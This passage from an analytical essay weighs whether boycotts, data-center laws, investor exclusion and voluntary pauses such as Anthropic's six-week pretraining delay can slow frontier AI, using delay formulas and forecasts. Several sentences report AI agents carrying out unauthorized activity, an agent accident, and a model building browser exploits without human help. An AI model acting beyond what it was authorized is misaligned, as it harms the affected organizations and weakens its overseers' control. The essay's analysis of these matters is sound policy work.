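The clearest consumer boycott began in early 2026, when a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It first objected to a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, just after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use and surveillance. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, published by TechCrunch.

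The one-day jump in removals was sharp, but it doesn't show how many people left for good. The organizers claimed about 1.5 million participants in early March, when ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users. Even if every participant had quit, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.2 percent of its users.

Many of those who left kept using AI. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose the same weekend, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. The boycott therefore moved some money from one frontier AI developer to another. It may have rewarded Anthropic for limiting how customers use its models, but it gave neither company a reason to build less capable models.

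Miller's prediction about suppliers has fared even worse, since Amazon and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI as well as supplying it.

### Laws that respond to public concern

Lawmakers have responded to public hostility to data centers. They introduced more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. New York adopted one, and Maine had earlier come within one House vote of doing so. In November some leading Democrats in the US House of Representatives called for a national moratorium, according to Planetizen, a news site about urban planning. Republicans have supported restrictions too, and the governor of Texas ordered an audit and a pause in new grid connections. But Data Center Watch finds little evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, so politicians who ignore it may not lose their seats.

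Lawyers at Beveridge & Diamond attribute New York's order to policymakers' growing concern about power grids, water and local communities. In this case, public concern became law and burdened companies. If many states issued similar orders, AI development could slow considerably, whatever the states' reasons. But the orders would slow useful and dangerous AI alike, and a company could resume building once it met the new conditions.

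Laws aimed at dangerous capabilities require much less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's yearly revenue. The act may help outsiders find out about dangerous behavior, but a developer can comply and still train a more capable model.

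### Growth over the same months

Technology companies increased their spending sharply as opposition grew. Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at $725 billion for 2026, up 77 percent from 2025. The $64 billion in projects that opponents stopped in the third quarter equals about 2 percent of the $3 trillion in future spending that the largest technology companies have committed to. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the opposition would have to become many times larger to reverse the growth in spending.

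Customer demand also continued to grow. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter, and more than a billion people now use AI.

Growth in spending doesn't prove that condemnation had no effect, because spending might have risen even faster without it. But the two best-known slowdowns at frontier AI developers had other stated causes. OpenAI's pause in September followed an accident with an AI agent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying its next model to improve security and alignment. Public pressure may have made Anthropic's decision easier to make or to explain to shareholders. There would be much stronger evidence that condemnation slows development if a company had postponed a training run because a county refused to let it build, but no such case is publicly known.

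Miller wrote about a backlash that could come at any time before 2043, and expected professionals' anger over lost jobs to take five to twenty years to develop. Three years of rising concern can't refute that forecast. But a backlash that takes a decade to affect the companies will come too late to delay any dangerous capabilities that arrive within the next few years.

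## If some AI developers stopped, would dangerous capabilities arrive later?

If the leading AI developer stopped, a rival would probably reach the same capabilities within about three months. A year's delay would require deep cuts by all the leading developers at once, and stigma and investor exclusion are far too weak to force them. But chips and experts are scarce, so rivals could not take over all of the work. One company's restraint might also make it easier to reach an agreement or pass a law.

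### If the leader stops

The world gets a dangerous capability when the first developer reaches it. Suppose company A would get there in 12 months and company B in 15. If A stops for good, the capability arrives in month 15, three months late. If A only pauses, then

delay = k × p, but never more than g

where p is the length of the pause, g is the gap between A and B, and k is the share of the pause that A doesn't make up later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the two extremes for k. Progress may simply resume at its old rate after the pause (k = 1), or the company may catch up to where it would have been anyway (k = 0). AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. With a six-week pause, a k of 0.5 and a three-month gap, the delay is three weeks.

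The gap is a firm maximum only if A's decision doesn't change B's speed. B might speed up by hiring A's staff, or slow down if it had been learning from A's models.

The gaps between leading AI developers are currently small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Test scores support this. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first place in October on an index that combines many tests, with 169 points each, and that Google's best model had 166. If either leader had stopped that month, the delay would have been close to zero, because the other already had an equally capable model. In November, Anthropic's Claude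 Fable 5.2 reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*). About a week later, OpenAI moved into second place on a different index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

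If every American developer stopped, Chinese developers would probably catch up in 3 to 12 months. These comparisons mostly use published models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so the real gaps could be longer.

### If every developer slows down

When all developers slow down together, no rival is left to overtake them, and the delay depends on how strongly progress responds to chips, money and staff. If developers keep a fraction f of the resources they would have used for research, and the capability would otherwise take T months, then

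delay = T × (1/f^ε − 1)

The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace depends on resources. Halving resources halves the pace if ε = 1 and reduces it to about 70 percent if ε = 0.5.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a competitor does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't do everything in parallel. That implies an ε of about 0.5. A reasonable high estimate is 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) concludes that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast, because developers also need chips to test new methods. This supports the higher value only loosely, because it concerns how fast computing power grows rather than how much of it a developer has.

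Twelve months is a plausible value for T. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

| Cut in every developer's research resources | Delay if ε = 0.5 | Delay if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 25% | 2 months | 4 months |
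| 50% | 5 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 36 months |

In a more detailed proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping research into new capabilities at 15 percent of each company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress once AI does the research) by a year. The company in their example uses 64 percent for such research, so the cap would cut that research computing by about three quarters. With ε at 0.5, the formula above gives a similar delay of 13 months.

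Investor exclusion could not cause a cut nearly that large. If investors with a quarter of all wealth excluded AI developers, it would cost the developers about a third of one percent of their yearly spending. Even if they cut their research by that amount, the capability would arrive only about a day late.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security for the model's weights (the file a thief would need to copy the model) and alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier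 Claude model pretraining to January*.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this slightly too low. The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, in which capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently software uses it. Researchers make the software more efficient with the help of AI assistants and chips for experiments, and better AI speeds up their work. Nobody knows exactly how strong these effects are, so the forecasters run the simulation with many plausible values, and the median summarizes a wide range of results.

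One late training run makes little difference in a simulation like this because research continues. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods in December, and the January run can use them. In the first formula, k is about 0.06, so Anthropic would make up roughly 94 percent of the pause. k could be higher if pretraining provides something that experiments can't, as OpenAI's chief scientist seems to believe. Moving 100 people to other work may also slow Anthropic.

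Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and the forecasters could both be right, since a product released six weeks late may lose customers to competitors while the underlying research hardly slows.

Anthropic's other experiment could matter more. It plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into further capabilities. Lifland projects that if this continued throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

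Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is a much longer delay than a single six-week pause would cause, because the waits repeatedly interrupt the process by which AI helps build its successor. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the effect is limited. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", which these waits would not provide. If Anthropic waited alone, the delay still couldn't be much longer than the gap to its rivals.

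### Where the work could move

Of the developers who might continue if others stopped, American politicians worry most about those in China. Chinese models already have some dangerous capabilities. In an offline test by Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help (Bogaart and colleagues). It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Stopping American development can no longer prevent this kind of attack, but it might delay worse ones.

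However, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would take longer to catch up than the length of today's gap, because they would have weaker models to distill (train on the answers of) and less advanced methods to steal. But a foreign government that can copy the leading model's weights overnight doesn't need to build its own model, so Anthropic's work on security may matter more than the six weeks.

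Work could also move to a less cautious American company. Users who boycotted ChatGPT moved to Claude within days, and researchers can change employers nearly as easily. Computing power is harder to move. Leicht points out in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that contracts guarantee the market leaders much of the limited supply of the best chips, so a small company can't easily take a leader's place. But a developer that stopped would have chips it no longer needed, and a close rival would gladly rent them.

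A state AI program, like the Israeli state company that took over cluster munition work, would be largely immune to stigma and investor exclusion. But it would need the same scarce experts as private developers, and some of them might refuse to work on weapons or surveillance.

Perhaps the easiest way for a company to avoid outside pressure is to keep its strongest model for its own research. It would lose revenue, but its critics would have no product to test and no customers to persuade. Condemning a release could even encourage this, because withholding the model would look like giving in.

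Larsen and Dean propose a way to make internal work visible. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. They admit that many cases are borderline, because safety research can improve capabilities too. But with audited totals, campaigners could see whether a company had slowed down.

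### Does condemnation punish openness?

A developer that publishes its risks gives critics more material to use against it than a secretive competitor does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complains that informing the public has brought Anthropic accusations of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. According to Parrack, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its AI agents. Each notice could become a news story. If campaigners choose their targets by counting admitted incidents, companies will have a reason to look less hard for incidents.

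Openness can also attract people. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then became more interested in the practice "almost without fail". In this account, the staff channel works through praise, much as Petrova thought praise had recruited governments to the weapons bans. But the story flatters Amodei's own company, and Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits mention the practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

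Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. Campaigners could reduce the risk by condemning companies for hiding incidents or breaking promises rather than for disclosing dangers. Laws requiring every large developer to report would also help, because honest companies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

### Governments can punish restraint or impose it

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

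The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

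This dispute was about how customers may use a model, not how capable it should be. But other developers will have noticed that a company can lose government business to a rival by setting limits on use. The weapons campaigns rarely faced this problem, since the United States didn't penalize Motorola for giving up landmine work.

The same government has also restrained AI companies much faster than any campaign could. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government then had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks.

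The June order shows that a government can stop a product almost at once, though withdrawing a model from customers doesn't prevent its developer from training a better one. Since the government has used its power in both directions within a year, a company can't count on official support if it decides to hold back. Campaigners may achieve more by changing what the government rewards than by shaming companies one at a time.

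### Reasons for optimism

If some developers stopped, others would probably make up only part of the lost work. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. Only the few leading developers have the chips and staff to train a frontier model quickly, so no outside supplier is ready to take over, unlike in police facial recognition. If one of five equal developers stopped and the others could use only half of its chips and staff, the field would lose a tenth of its resources. In the table above, that corresponds to a delay of three to six weeks, even if the developer that stopped had not been in the lead.

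Parrack adds that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, not a lead of a few months in research. Steadier work might not take any longer, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. This is a good argument to make to companies. But if slowing down doesn't make development take longer overall, it doesn't delay dangerous capabilities, and the benefit would have to come from fewer accidents and better security.

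One company's pause could also make an agreement easier to reach. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, according to Lifland and colleagues. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the idea the same day, Parekh reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed the idea, and neither Washington nor Beijing took it up. Public support requires very little of a company, but a company that has endorsed slower progress is easier to criticize if it speeds up.

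Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. On this view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. A pause would be much more valuable for starting negotiations than for the weeks of delay it adds. But China would have to be able to verify the pause, which is hard when research goes on inside the companies.

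Voluntary restraint may also make legislation easier. Larsen and Dean argue that lawmakers can write a workable rule faster if companies have already built and tested a system for disclosing their computing power. Anthropic's 14-day wait could serve as a trial for the longer one that Amodei wants Congress to require. But early steps don't always lead further. The United States banned landmine exports but didn't join the treaty, and a company can argue that its voluntary measures make a law unnecessary. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example, arguing that the company has to stay near the front to do so and that this pushes its rivals to go faster.
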